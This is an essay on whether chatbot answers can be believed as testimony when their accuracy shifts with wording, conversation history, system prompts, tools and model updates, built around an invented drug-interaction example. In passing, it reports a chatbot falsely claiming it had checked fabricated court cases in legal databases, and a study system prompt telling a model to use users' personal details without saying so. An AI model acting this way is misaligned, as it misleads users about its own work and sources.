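# Whether a language model's answers can be reliable testimony when its accuracy depends on context

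## The question: believing a source whose accuracy changes with the wording

In philosophy, testimony is telling someone that something is so, in court or elsewhere, in a way that can lead the hearer to believe it on the teller's word. Robin Hill, writing in Communications of the ACM, includes anything one person tells another, in speech or writing. People know their own birthdays because their parents told them, and they find a restaurant by following a stranger's directions. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought no kind of reasoning "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes the remark and adds that most philosophers accept testimony as an important source of knowledge. They disagree about how and when it works.

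Large language models now answer questions in much the same form. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a text plausibly, and a chatbot is such a model with a conversational interface. The answers often read like those of a well-informed person, but a model can answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another that means the same thing. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) asks how a reader should decide whether to believe a chatbot's output. Magnus surveys the strategies people use with more familiar sources and argues from this that chatbots pose a new problem. Uneven accuracy makes the problem harder, because how often a model is right depends on which questions one counts.

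### What counts as testimony

Philosophers disagree about what makes an utterance testimony, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the main definitions. Under C. A. J. Coady's demanding definition, the statement must be evidence for the claim and be offered as evidence; the speaker must have the competence, authority or credentials to state the claim truly; and the statement must bear on an open question and address people who need evidence about it. Critics reply that someone whom everyone knows to be unreliable on a topic still testifies when he makes claims about it, even though his statements are not evidence for them. Elizabeth Fricker's much looser definition restricts neither the subject matter nor the speaker's relation to the facts.

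Jennifer Lackey distinguishes speaker testimony, which requires a speaker who reasonably intends to convey the information, from hearer testimony, which requires only that the hearer reasonably takes an act of communication as conveying it. A model's answers could more easily count as hearer testimony because it doesn't depend on the speaker's intentions, though someone could still deny that a model performs an act of communication.

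### When a hearer may believe

DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, explains the central dispute with two cases. In the first, a friend tells a driver that the main road through town is shut for construction. The driver knows that the friend is truthful and usually right about such things, and sees no reason for a lie. The road is in fact shut, and the driver now knows it. In the second, the driver hears the same news from a new neighbour whom the driver has never met. The driver has no evidence either way about the neighbour's reliability but believes the report, which is again true. The dispute is over whether the driver has any justification for believing the neighbour.

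Reductionists answer no. They hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons must not rest on more testimony. The hearer must also have no undefeated defeater. A defeater is information that removes or weakens a person's justification for a belief, such as the driver having just watched traffic flow freely down the main road. Reductionism gets its name from the claim that justification by testimony reduces to perception, memory and inference. The driver heard the friend say it, remembers that the friend's earlier reports were true, and infers that this one probably is too.

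Anti-reductionists answer yes. A hearer may believe what a speaker says unless the hearer has a defeater, and the driver has none. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, based this view on people's natural tendencies to speak the truth and to believe what others say.

Reductionists commonly object that a presumption of trust makes people gullible, since it seems to permit believing an anonymous blogger the reader knows nothing about. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, who defend anti-reductionism, reply that the hearer must stay alert for defeaters, which is less work than searching for them. Against reductionism, the common objection is that small children surely learn from their parents, even though they cannot have checked their parents' record. Lackey draws on both views, holding that the hearer needs some positive reasons, though weaker ones than reductionists demand, and that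 the speaker must in fact be reliable.

For language models, the more useful disagreement is among reductionists. Global reductionists want reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable, while local reductionists want reasons to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one objection to the global view is that testimony varies too much in reliability to be judged as a whole, since friends, for example, are very accurate about which music they like but much less accurate about politics.

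The same objection applies within a single chatbot. A local reductionist who reads an answer about medicine needs reasons to trust the chatbot on medical questions, and perhaps on medical questions worded in that way. A good overall record may not supply them. Anti-reductionists have to decide whether the common knowledge that models sometimes fail because of how a question is worded is a defeater for every answer, for some answers, or for none. They would also need a new basis for the presumption of trust, because Reid based his on a claim about human nature.

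### Reliability as the standard

According to process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, a belief is justified if the type of process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. The theory leaves the required share of true beliefs vague, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts it well above one half.

Testimony involves at least two processes, one by which the speaker comes to make a statement and one by which the hearer accepts or rejects it. A reliabilist can judge testimony by the reliability of either process or both. Reliabilism suits machines better than some other standards because it depends on results, not on what the source believes or intends. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that chatbots increasingly meet reliabilist criteria for knowledge but still fail internalist ones,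 which require rational grounds the believer can access.

Reliability here means the share of true outputs among all outputs of a stated kind. Nobody can give a model's reliability without naming the kind of output, and the outputs of one model differ for several reasons.

### Why one model gives different answers

The most familiar reason a model's answers vary is chance. A model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore diverge at a single word and end in opposite claims. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time.

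Commercial services often fail to give the same answer to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the failure to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Batch size varies with traffic, so an answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, are affected most. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that small rounding differences in the first tokens can grow into different lines of reasoning and affect accuracy.

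Whether a model answers correctly usually depends more on the user's wording than on chance. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave four models questions from three test sets, put each question in seven equivalent wordings, and drew five answers to each wording. In 11 of the 12 pairings of a model with a test set, answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than repeated answers to one wording. For example, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the small open model Qwen-3 8B disagreed with itself in 6.6% of repeated samples and in 17.2% of cases across different wordings. The one exception was a model that got about 1% of its questions right, which left little room for disagreement. All four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the effects may differ in size for the strongest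 current systems.

The model also normally receives earlier turns of the conversation along with the user's question. *SF-AMS* (2026), which describes a memory system for chatbots, gives a template that puts the recent conversation, stored memories and a list of the user's traits before the user's latest message. A mistaken remark from ten minutes ago may therefore still be in the input when the user asks something new.

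The company that runs a chatbot usually adds a system prompt to the model's input, a set of standing directions that users do not normally see. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, the system prompt for some participants supplied their personal details and directed the model to work these into its answers without openly stating them. Two people in such a study could type the same question and send the model quite different inputs.

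A model's answers can also depend on its tools. With a search engine or a drug database, it can look a fact up, but without one it has to rely on what it learned in training. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) makes the related point that in commercial products, features of the system around the model help determine the output, so users may never see some text that the model itself could produce.

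Finally, developers replace their models. Faghih and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which an update broke inputs that had worked. A user who has learned which questions a chatbot handles well may have learned this from a version that is no longer running.

A person who consults a language model is relying on the model together with the prompts, records, tools and checks used for the task. A success rate measured with one such combination may not hold for another, even if both have the same product name.

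### An invented example: the drug question

The following case and its figures are fictional. A user takes two medicines together and wrongly assumes the combination is harmless. The user asks a chatbot, in everyday words, something like "Since these two are fine together, should I take them in the morning or at night?" An answer counts as right only if it corrects the assumption. The user sees one answer and has to decide whether to believe it.

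Suppose that testers have measured this same arrangement thoroughly and obtained these results:

| Set of cases | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| All questions in the test | 9,200 of 10,000 | 92% |
| Questions on drug interactions | 880 of 1,000 | 88% |
| Drug-interaction questions in lay wording | 312 of 400 | 78% |
| Drug-interaction questions in lay wording that contain a false assumption | 33 of 60 | 55% |
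| This exact prompt, run 20 times | 19 of 20 | 95% |

The top four rows are nested sets, and nothing in them conflicts. By subtraction, the model answered 568 of the 600 drug-interaction questions in professional wording correctly, or about 95%. The 400 in lay wording make up two fifths of the drug questions but account for 88 of the 120 errors. When the 60 questions with a false assumption are removed from those 400, the model is right on 279 of the remaining 340, or 82%. Lay wording and false assumptions are each associated with lower accuracy in this example.

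For the bottom row, the testers instead repeated one prompt with the same wording, so only run-to-run variation in the model's answers remained. A result of 95% there is compatible with 55% in the row above. The model might answer 33 of the 60 questions correctly nearly every time and the other 27 wrongly nearly every time. The average would then be about 55%, although hardly any question would have a success rate near 55%.

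The user can't see any of this. A developer advertising the product would probably quote something like the 92%, while a pharmacist worried about patients who start from a mistake would look at the 55%. Running the prompt twenty times is easy, but users can't score the runs without knowing the right answer, which is what they were asking for.

Each percentage in the table measures accuracy over a set of answers, while the single answer the user reads is either right or wrong. It is unclear which percentage should apply to that answer, because all five descriptions fit the way the user formed the belief equally well. The user asked this model a question, asked it about drug interactions, and so on down to giving it this exact prompt. Under process reliabilism, the belief might be justified under one description but not under another, which philosophers call the generality problem.

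Four positions give different accounts of what the user may do with the answer:

- Model outputs are not testimony, because no speaker stands behind them; in the terms of *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a model inherits artifacts of human testimony without a testifier's standing.
- Model outputs can be treated as testimony, since people already receive them that way in ordinary conversation and, as *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues, the design of chatbots invites them to.
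- Models are reliable but unsafe sources, the view of Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, who means that a belief resting on a model's word alone could easily have been false even if the model is usually right.
- Models are instruments with a working range, much like thermometers, and a user may rely on an output if the question falls inside the range over which tests have shown the instrument to be accurate.

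## The view that model outputs are not testimony

If the chatbot in the drug example correctly warns the user that the two medicines are dangerous together, and the user believes it, some philosophers would still say that nobody has told the user anything. They can hold this view even if they think chatbots are accurate. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, begin with a child whose chronic pain 17 doctors had failed to diagnose. The mother entered the child's medical records into ChatGPT and got the right diagnosis. Álvarez and Espinosa accept that the diagnosis was right but deny that ChatGPT testified, because they think testimony needs a speaker who is accountable to other people for what is said.

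### What a speaker adds by telling

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example from Kant to separate giving evidence from giving one's word. A man who packs a suitcase in front of someone, with no plan to travel, gives misleading evidence that he is about to leave, but he has not asked anyone to believe anything. If he says "I am leaving town", he invites the other person to believe him and takes responsibility for the truth of the statement.

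The assurance view of testimony starts from this difference. It is a form of anti-reductionism, and on this view a speaker gives the hearer a reason to believe by taking responsibility for what she says. The philosopher Richard Moran set it out in *Getting Told and Being Believed* and later in a book. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Exchange of Words*, a review of that book, Moran's account of telling has three parts:

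- The speaker intends the hearer to gain a distinctive kind of reason to believe the claim.
- She intends the hearer to recognise that she is freely taking responsibility for its truth, which gives the hearer a right to complain if it is false or if she can't support it.
- She intends this recognition to help explain why the hearer now has the reason.

In the review's example, a guest who watches the host walk to the fridge for another beer has evidence that there is beer in the fridge. The host has promised nothing, but would take on responsibility for the guest's belief by saying "there's beer in the fridge."

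In Edward Hinchman's version, a speaker who tells someone something also invites him to trust her (*Telling as Inviting to Trust*, 2005). In one example, a man looks as if he needs the time, and a woman tells him it is noon. If he doesn't regard this as any reason to think it is noon, she may feel slighted, unless he only doubts her watch. She would have no such complaint if he had overheard her telling somebody else, because she would not have invited him to trust her. A hearer can also ignore the invitation and believe the speaker because of her good record, which Hinchman calls treating her as a "truth-gauge". Trust gives the hearer no justification if the speaker is unreliable on the subject, or if there is good evidence of her unreliability that the hearer ought to have.

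On these accounts, even a perfectly accurate model would not give testimony. Suppose a chatbot has never been wrong about drug interactions. Its record might justify great confidence in its answers, but the user would be relying on it as an instrument, like a gauge. The chatbot has not freely accepted an obligation to the user, and it loses nothing it cares about if the user comes to harm. Sparrow et al. (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Testimony Gap*, drawing on the work of Robert Brandom, who treats asserting a claim as an action. They argue that only moral agents can give and evaluate reasons in discourse, so if nobody can hold a machine responsible for its actions, nobody can hold it accountable for the quality of its claims.

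Chatbots often apologise when a user points out a mistake, which can look like accepting responsibility. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz doubt in *Chatbot Apologies* (2025) that chatbots are the kind of agent that can apologise. The assurance view gives a similar reason to doubt that they can assure anyone.

*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that we cannot treat the company as the speaker, as if the chatbot spoke on its behalf, and that responsibility for the speech act seems to belong to the chatbot itself. Philosophers would then have to conclude either that chatbots don't speak or that the notion of responsibility needs to be broader.

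### Trusting an informant who has no beliefs

Pritchard's argument is based on belief rather than responsibility. Pritchard distinguishes trust in persons from trust in objects. A skydiver trusts a parachute to open but isn't betrayed if it fails. People can betray trust, and trusting them takes more than relying on them. A client who doesn't trust a careless tax adviser might still rely on the adviser because the adviser's boss audits the work.

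Pritchard then proposes a minimal condition for trusting a person as an informant, which is that they believe the information they present. A liar who is mistaken about the facts, and so tells the truth by accident, doesn't meet this condition. Neither does Jennifer Lackey's creationist teacher, who teaches evolution well without believing it. Pritchard thinks pupils who found out would feel betrayed, even though what they had learned was correct.

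Pritchard thinks generative AI cannot meet the condition because it has no beliefs to present. Models learn to mimic human reasoning from many examples and do not understand the language they produce. A chatbot is therefore more like a thermometer than a liar, since a liar has beliefs to hide. Pritchard thinks people tend to trust chatbots as persons because of the ELIZA effect, in which humanlike output leads users to assume humanlike thought. The effect is named after an early chatbot. Pritchard leaves open that a future kind of AI could meet the condition if it really understood its outputs, but doubts that AI agents built on today's models will.

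The argument depends on the claim that chatbots understand nothing, not on how often they are wrong. Pritchard mostly takes this claim from other authors, and some researchers reject it.

### The thought behind the text

In *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), TsviBT, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that how a reader should interpret a text and respond to it depends on what produced it. Someone might object that a reader only ever deals with the words, so if a pharmacist and a chatbot produce the same sentence about the same two drugs, it seems that the reader should treat both alike. TsviBT answers that this objection wrongly assumes that text "screens off" thought, meaning that once the reader has the text, the process behind it makes no further difference.

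TsviBT's main examples concern what happens after someone makes a claim. People who assert things stake some of their reputation, so others can learn whom to believe about mathematics and whom to believe about emotions. Listeners can ask them for definitions, examples and remaining doubts. They can also trace a claim back to its origin. If Carol calls Alice a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but both rely on Eve, their reports are not independent evidence. TsviBT describes a model's text as unsourced summaries of what people generally say, which a reader cannot trace in this way.

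A commenter on the essay compares two posts. One contains a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a claim about sequences of whole numbers, and anyone can easily check the disproof. The other contains first-person accounts of human rights abuses, collected from Vietnam veterans in nursing homes. If a model turned out to have written both, the number would be just as valuable, but the veterans' accounts would be worthless. How a text was produced therefore matters most when readers can't check its content. The case of the user with the two medicines falls in between, because a pharmacist could check the answer but the user cannot.

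TsviBT's essay is mainly about people who publish a model's text as if they had written it. Much of what it says about reputation and sources also applies when someone privately asks a chatbot a question, but some of its claims are too strong. TsviBT writes that a model will not correct itself, run experiments or gain new information. One commenter replied that GPT-5 had written code, corrected itself and looked things up when given a hard enough task. Another thought that anyone who interacts with models can see that mental states lie behind their words. TsviBT replied that models may well have the mental states people use for grammar and for facts such as the capital of Iraq, but that they lack the "distal" ones, the deeper processes that create concepts. That concession matters for a drug question, because an answer about two known medicines requires the right facts but no new concepts.

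### The charge of bullshit

Critics of chatbots often put the point about missing thought more bluntly. In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) object to calling a chatbot's false claims lies or hallucinations. They prefer "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense. A liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them. A bullshitter's statements need not be false, but Frankfurt writes that a bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive people about "his enterprise" (quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*). He seems to be reporting how things are, but he has no interest in whether the report is true.

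Hicks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bullshit. James Humphries explains in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit* that soft bullshit is anything a speaker produces without regard for the truth, while hard bullshit also involves an attempt to deceive the audience about what the speaker is doing. According to *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a critical response to their paper, Hicks and colleagues place ChatGPT at least in the soft category and possibly in the hard one.

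Pritchard (2026), in *AI and Bullshit*, rejects the label "bullshit" for model outputs but keeps most of the criticism. Bullshitters put truth below other aims, such as impressing people or getting a job. A model has no aims among which truth could rank low, so Pritchard thinks that even "indifferent to the truth" misdescribes it. Pritchard still finds the comparison useful because bullshitters and models fail as informants in similar ways. Trustworthy informants are generally disposed to assert only what they believe. Typical liars have roughly this disposition, since they lie only when it suits them, but bullshitters lack it. A model without beliefs also lacks it and, unlike a bullshitter, could not acquire it. Pritchard makes a separate argument about safety, which is that both could easily have produced a falsehood even when they are usually right.

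Pritchard's correction seems right, and it limits what the charge can prove. A thermometer has no regard for the truth either, but people sensibly believe thermometers because a physical process ties the reading to the temperature. A chatbot's answers are bad grounds for belief only if nothing comparable ties them to the facts. Pritchard thinks nothing does, because people form beliefs in response to the world, whereas a model learns only from what people have written about it. But written records carry a lot of information about drugs, and developers can train models further to give correct answers, so how closely the answers then follow the facts is an empirical question.

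### Whether "quasi-testimony" would do

A compromise would be to put chatbot output in its own category. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller proposed the term "quasi-testimony" for machine output that is designed to resemble testimony and that conforms to a norm resembling or borrowed from the norms of testimony. Their example is a recorded boarding announcement. Passengers predict that it will be right and also think that it ought to be.

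Álvarez and Espinosa argue that the resemblance is superficial in the case of generative AI. Listeners can almost certainly trace an airport recording to a person or organisation that decided what it should say and is responsible for it. But nobody decided what a chatbot would say about a particular pair of drugs or could have predicted it exactly. They also object that the definition is too broad, because a tsunami alert could satisfy it without processing any language.

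Their other argument, about sanctions, draws on an early version of *AI assertion*. In that version, Butlin and Viebahn say that a system can assert things only if its outputs have a descriptive function and it is open to sanction. Sanction requires that listeners track the speaker's credibility, that the speaker be sensitive to this, and that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn think a language model could meet the first two requirements but not the last, since a bad reputation may cost the company money but doesn't harm the model.

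Álvarez and Espinosa also draw on Bernard Williams, who argued in 1973 that a person can believe one thing and say another without any fault in their mind, whereas a machine whose output departs from its internal state has broken down. Williams concluded that machines have at most something like beliefs, which he called "B-states", and that they assert things only in a metaphorical sense.

The comparison with the airport is less clear-cut than Álvarez and Espinosa suggest. A company also chooses to offer a chatbot, trains it and blocks some kinds of answer, so a reader can trace the output to an organisation even though no employee chose the words. Álvarez and Espinosa say that their conclusion has only theoretical value in everyday life, where people seem to give chatbots the kind of credit they give experts.

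### Checking a chatbot as one checks a website

A reader could stop treating a chatbot's answers as testimony and instead judge them like pages on an unfamiliar website. People decide every day whether to believe pages by authors they know nothing about. Drawing on earlier work on Wikipedia, Magnus describes five of the methods they use and argues that each works badly on a chatbot.

The most familiar method is to ask whether the source is an authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot be one, because it has a model of what people write but no independent model of the world they write about. A model trained on everything people have written about chess might play well for a while, then make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer. Magnus considers a counterexample by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a model only on records of games of the board game Othello and found strong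 evidence that it had an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that a chatbot also learns from commentary on Othello and essays on Shakespeare's play, so any model of the board is only a small part of its model of discourse, and other context can overwhelm it. Magnus thus concedes that training on records of games can produce a model of the game, so the disagreement is about how often other context interferes with that model.

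Readers also judge a source by its style. Someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics, so a fluent style is a fair sign of knowledge in people. Training teaches a chatbot to write like an expert whether or not the content is right, so its style is weak evidence of knowledge.

Plausibility is a better guide to whether a chatbot's claim is true, but it gives more reason to reject claims than to accept them. ChatGPT told Magnus that the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, though neither Popper nor Lewis is in the name. When a person sincerely asserts something plausible and little depends on it, that may be enough reason to believe it. Magnus argues that a chatbot doesn't distinguish between asserting and guessing, so its confident tone gives no further reason to believe a plausible claim.

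A reader can also test a source on familiar topics and, if it does well, trust it on others. Magnus calls this calibration, though "spot-checking" avoids confusion with the match between confidence and accuracy. It works on ordinary sources because their knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where the reader's does. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis at the start of a session, it replied that it had no information. When Magnus first asked about inductive risk, a much-discussed related topic, ChatGPT could answer that question well and then produce several paragraphs about the thesis that were often badly wrong. The spot check had helped cause the false answer. This is the most damaging of Magnus's examples for a source whose accuracy depends on context, because a user who tests a chatbot on familiar drugs also changes the input for a later question about an unfamiliar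 one.

The last method is to consult several sources and believe what they agree on. Magnus thinks asking the same chatbot again, or other chatbots, adds little. In 2023, for example, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had supplied were real, and it answered that it had double-checked them in legal databases. The cases did not exist, and ChatGPT had no access to any database. Magnus sees little reason to include the chatbot if the reader also consults traditional sources.

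Magnus says other methods, or several methods together, might still work. Some of this is also out of date, because Magnus tested ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023 and current models can search the web and run code. A chatbot that links to a medicines regulator's page gives the reader an authority to check, and one answer can cite several independent sources. A chatbot with access to a legal database could actually have searched for the lawyers' cases. The reader then relies on the sources and on the model to choose and summarise them correctly. A reader who never opens the links benefits only to the extent that searching has made the model more accurate. Search also does little to make style a sign of knowledge again, and earlier turns of a conversation can still affect later answers.

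### Replies to the case

Some philosophers ascribe beliefs to language models, or at least hold that their outputs have content. Functionalists hold that a belief is any internal state that plays the right role in guiding what a system does. A model's representation of an Othello board may count as a simple belief in this sense, because it guides the model's next move. If functionalists are right, a model could meet Pritchard's belief condition. Magnus puts the burden of proof on them to show that any such beliefs resemble the knowledge and sincerity that trust in people requires. The functionalist reply is weaker against the assurance view, because a model could believe what it says about two drugs and still have no responsibility towards the user and nothing to lose.

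The assurance view may also be too strict for human speakers. The reviewer of Moran's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that young children tell people where their toys are, though they rarely, if ever, take responsibility in Moran's sense. The reviewer concludes that assuring is one way of telling among several. If so, the lack of an assurance does not by itself show that a chatbot has told the user nothing.

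A more serious problem is that the lack of a responsible speaker does not make an answer less likely to be true. The reviewer's own view is that an assurance gives a reason to believe a claim because a speaker would hardly expose herself to complaint without good grounds, which means that people who give assurances tend to have good grounds. Putriningrum argues in *The Importance of Sincerity* that a speaker's assurance is only weak support by itself. If testing showed that a chatbot's answers to some kind of question were nearly always right, the user would have a good reason to believe them without any assurance.

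Hinchman can accept much of this. He allows people to trust their memory and eyesight if these are reliable on the matter at hand, even though neither involves an invitation to trust. If nobody has testified, the user loses the anti-reductionist's presumption in favour of a speaker's word. That presumption covers the new neighbour but would not extend to a chatbot, so the user would need evidence that the chatbot is reliable on the subject of the question.

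Hinchman asks in a footnote how broadly to define such a subject. A memory of breakfast, for instance, could have as its subject what the person ate this morning or everything they did in the past twenty-four hours. He sees no way to settle this without the full context and doubts that it matters. But the breadth does matter in the invented drug example, because the chatbot does far worse on questions like the user's than on the test as a whole.

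## The view that model outputs can be treated as testimony

Pritchard objects to treating chatbots as informants because they have no beliefs to present. Jennifer Lackey's *Learning from Words* (2008), though written about people, suggests a reply. She argues that hearers learn from a speaker's statements, and that a reliable statement can give them knowledge even if the speaker doesn't believe it.

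### Reliable statements without belief

Lackey rejects what she calls the belief view of testimony. On this view, a speaker transmits a belief to the hearer, along with whatever knowledge or justification comes with it (Faulkner 2009, *Review, Lackey, "Learning from Words"*). The hearer can then know something on a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it too. Lackey's case against this requirement depends on counterexamples.

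In one of Lackey's examples, a devoutly Christian teacher called Stella believes in creationism on faith. She admits that the evidence against it is overwhelming, and she thinks a teacher should present whatever the evidence best supports. After some research she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and the pupils believe her. Lackey holds that the pupils now know this, although Stella neither knows nor believes it.

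Another case concerns a "consistent liar" called Bertha, whose brain lesion makes her mistake each animal on a list for the next one. A surgeon then modifies the lesion so that whenever she sets out to make a statement about one animal, she makes it about the animal before it on the list. If the list runs deer, horse, cow, and Bertha sees a deer, she believes it is a horse but says "deer". The two errors cancel out, so she tells her listeners the truth even though her own beliefs about these animals are false.

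Faulkner thinks neither of Lackey's cases succeeds. Somebody knew about *Homo erectus* before Stella did her research, and her words connect the pupils to that person's knowledge. Bertha's listeners can learn from her, but only by treating her like a thermometer and relying on her record. Faulkner regards that as ordinary induction, and concludes that Lackey's theory is a sophisticated form of reductionism.

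Zimmerman (2008), in a review that shares the title of the book *Learning from Words*, accepts the case of Stella, the teacher, but thinks that speakers' minds still matter. Liars and flatterers vastly outnumber people like her, so listeners have good reason to reject statements that don't reflect the speaker's views. Fraser, in another review with the same title, adds that hearers who discover that someone is deliberately ignoring evidence have a reason to doubt what that person says. These are good reasons for caution about people, because a gap between what they say and what they believe often comes from a wish to mislead or from poor judgement. If a model has no beliefs, it can't have such a gap, and we only need to ask whether its statements are reliable.

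### If Stella's answers depended on the question

Stella's rule about evidence doesn't depend on how a pupil words a question. Suppose instead that she gives the scientific answer to questions from the textbook but the biblical one when a child asks, "Since God made people, when did he do it?" If most questions come from the textbook, most of her answers are still true, but a pupil who happens to use the textbook's wording gets a true answer by luck. According to Zimmerman, Lackey's argument covers testimony that is safe and sensitive as well as reliable, which means roughly that it could not easily have been false and that the speaker would not have given it if it had been. The altered Stella's answers may not meet these conditions even when they are correct.

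A language model whose accuracy depends on wording is more like the altered Stella, but Faulkner's reply about the original Stella also partly applies. Pharmacologists wrote some of the text that models learn from, so a correct answer about two medicines may connect the user to what a pharmacologist knows. But if the model has merely accepted the user's mistaken assumption, its answer doesn't connect them to anyone's knowledge.

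Bertha's reliability extends only to the animals on her list. To describe a model's reliability this way, one would have to list wordings as well as topics. If the surgery worked when people asked Bertha "What was that?" but failed when they asked "That was a horse, wasn't it?", listeners would need to know this before they relied on her. Lackey's cases show at most that a source without beliefs can give people knowledge. They don't show that a source can do this just by being accurate on average.

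Zimmerman raises a related difficulty about Lackey's demand for reliability. A man called Fred has good reason to trust Helen, who wrongly tells him that her friend is an expert on birds. Lackey says Fred isn't justified in believing what the friend says about albatrosses, because the friend is unreliable on birds. Zimmerman asks why the relevant method should be trusting this friend about birds, which is unreliable, rather than trusting the people Helen recommends, which is reliable. This is the generality problem again, and a chatbot's user faces it too.

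### Freiman's "AI-testimony"

Lackey herself doesn't extend her theory to machines. Her definition of hearer testimony seems to leave room for them, but Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, points out that she also says testimonial beliefs come from persons, who have intentions, desires and goals. Freiman finds three assumptions behind the usual refusal to count machines as testifiers:

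- A testifier must intend to testify. Elizabeth Fricker therefore calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony", though she allows that passengers can learn from them.
- Others must be able to assess a testifier as rational and responsible. Sanford Goldberg notes that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or their own use of the program.
- A testifier must be something people can trust and not merely rely on, and many philosophers think that only people qualify.

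Freiman agrees that machines lack all of these qualities. But intentions may not be necessary even for human testimony, since readers learn from Sylvia Plath's diaries, which she did not write for them and which were published after her death. Freiman assigns responsibility and trust to the people and institutions behind a system. Because so many of them contribute to an output, it may be hard to say who should be held responsible for a mistake, and Freiman leaves that problem for later work.

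Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", with three conditions. First, the output must state a proposition or allow the hearer to infer one. Second, an AI must generate it, and an algorithm must deliver it without another person's direct involvement. Third, the hearer must experience it much as they would a person's testimony, which is a matter of degree. A defibrillator's recorded instructions fail the second condition because no AI composed them. A phone that reads out a brother's text message also fails, because the brother is testifying. Answers from a chatbot normally pass.

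None of these conditions concerns reliability. Under Freiman's full definition, a person obtains knowledge by AI-testimony if the conditions hold and the proposition is true. Taken literally, this definition implies that the user in the drug example would gain knowledge whenever the chatbot was right, even by luck. Freiman may intend only to identify the kind of source involved, but then a theory of justification is still needed to determine when beliefs from that source count as knowledge.

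### Bell's alternative: modelling an AI as a testifier

In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis in philosophy at Virginia Tech, Bell (2026) objects that new concepts like Freiman's do little to answer the questions people have about AI. Learning that two AI systems both give AI-testimony does not help someone choose between them on an unfamiliar subject. That person needs to know which features of the systems make an answer more believable.

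A new definition can also exclude cases worth studying. Bell imagines a student who asks several models for an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union and submits one of the results. The professor recognises it as a model's work but still learns something from it about Soviet media. Freiman's definition might exclude the essay because the student chose it, although the professor seems to have learnt from a model's testimony. Bell thinks it is too early to know which new concepts philosophers need.

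Bell's own proposal is to reason about an AI as if it were a human testifier, without claiming that it is one, unless the two clearly differ in a way that matters to the question. He adapts the philosopher Mary Hesse's account of analogies in science, which gives three tests for carrying a conclusion over from people to machines:

- The person and the AI have similar observable features.
- In the human case, those features cause or otherwise account for the property of interest, such as deserving a hearer's deference.
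- No known difference between the two would break that connection in the AI.

People choose between rival human experts by looking at their track records, their possible biases and whether other experts agree with them. These things matter because they bear on who is likely to be right, and Bell thinks they do so whether or not the source has intentions. People can therefore choose between two AI systems in the same way. Bell adds that this doesn't anthropomorphise the systems, since nobody has to attribute human qualities to them literally.

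In a table of similarities, Bell compares the way human speakers tailor testimony to an audience with an AI's sensitivity to prompts and context. This analogy is weak where accuracy is at stake. A pharmacist may choose simpler words for a frightened patient but should reach the same conclusion about the two medicines, whereas rewording a question can change a model's conclusion. Hesse's third test is supposed to detect this kind of difference.

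Bell allows philosophers to adjust the imagined human. For a medical AI with a flat manner, they can imagine a doctor who lacks normal emotional responses. For a chatbot, they could imagine a pharmacist whose advice changes with the patient's phrasing. This comparison is useful because a sensible patient would want to know which phrasings cause trouble before relying on the pharmacist. But someone still has to test the chatbot to find out which phrasings cause it trouble. Bell accepts a limit of this kind, saying the method is poorly suited to "hard" questions, such as what a language model must be like for its outputs to justify belief, because the answer depends on the model's training and on whether it retrieves documents.

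### A track record of what?

Reductionists could accept either proposal and still say that the user needs positive reasons to believe the chatbot. The obvious reason is a good track record on questions of the same kind. But the user in the drug example doesn't know that the assumption is mistaken, so they can't tell that the 55% figure applies. They could still notice that the question rests on an assumption they haven't checked.

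Elizabeth Fricker's version of reductionism requires more than a track record. According to DuVall, it says the hearer should look for the best explanation of why the speaker made the statement, and trust the speaker if that explanation includes sincerity and competence. DuVall thinks people can't do this for a language model, even a trustworthy one, because it has no body language or evident motive for lying or telling the truth, and it answers whether or not it has the information.

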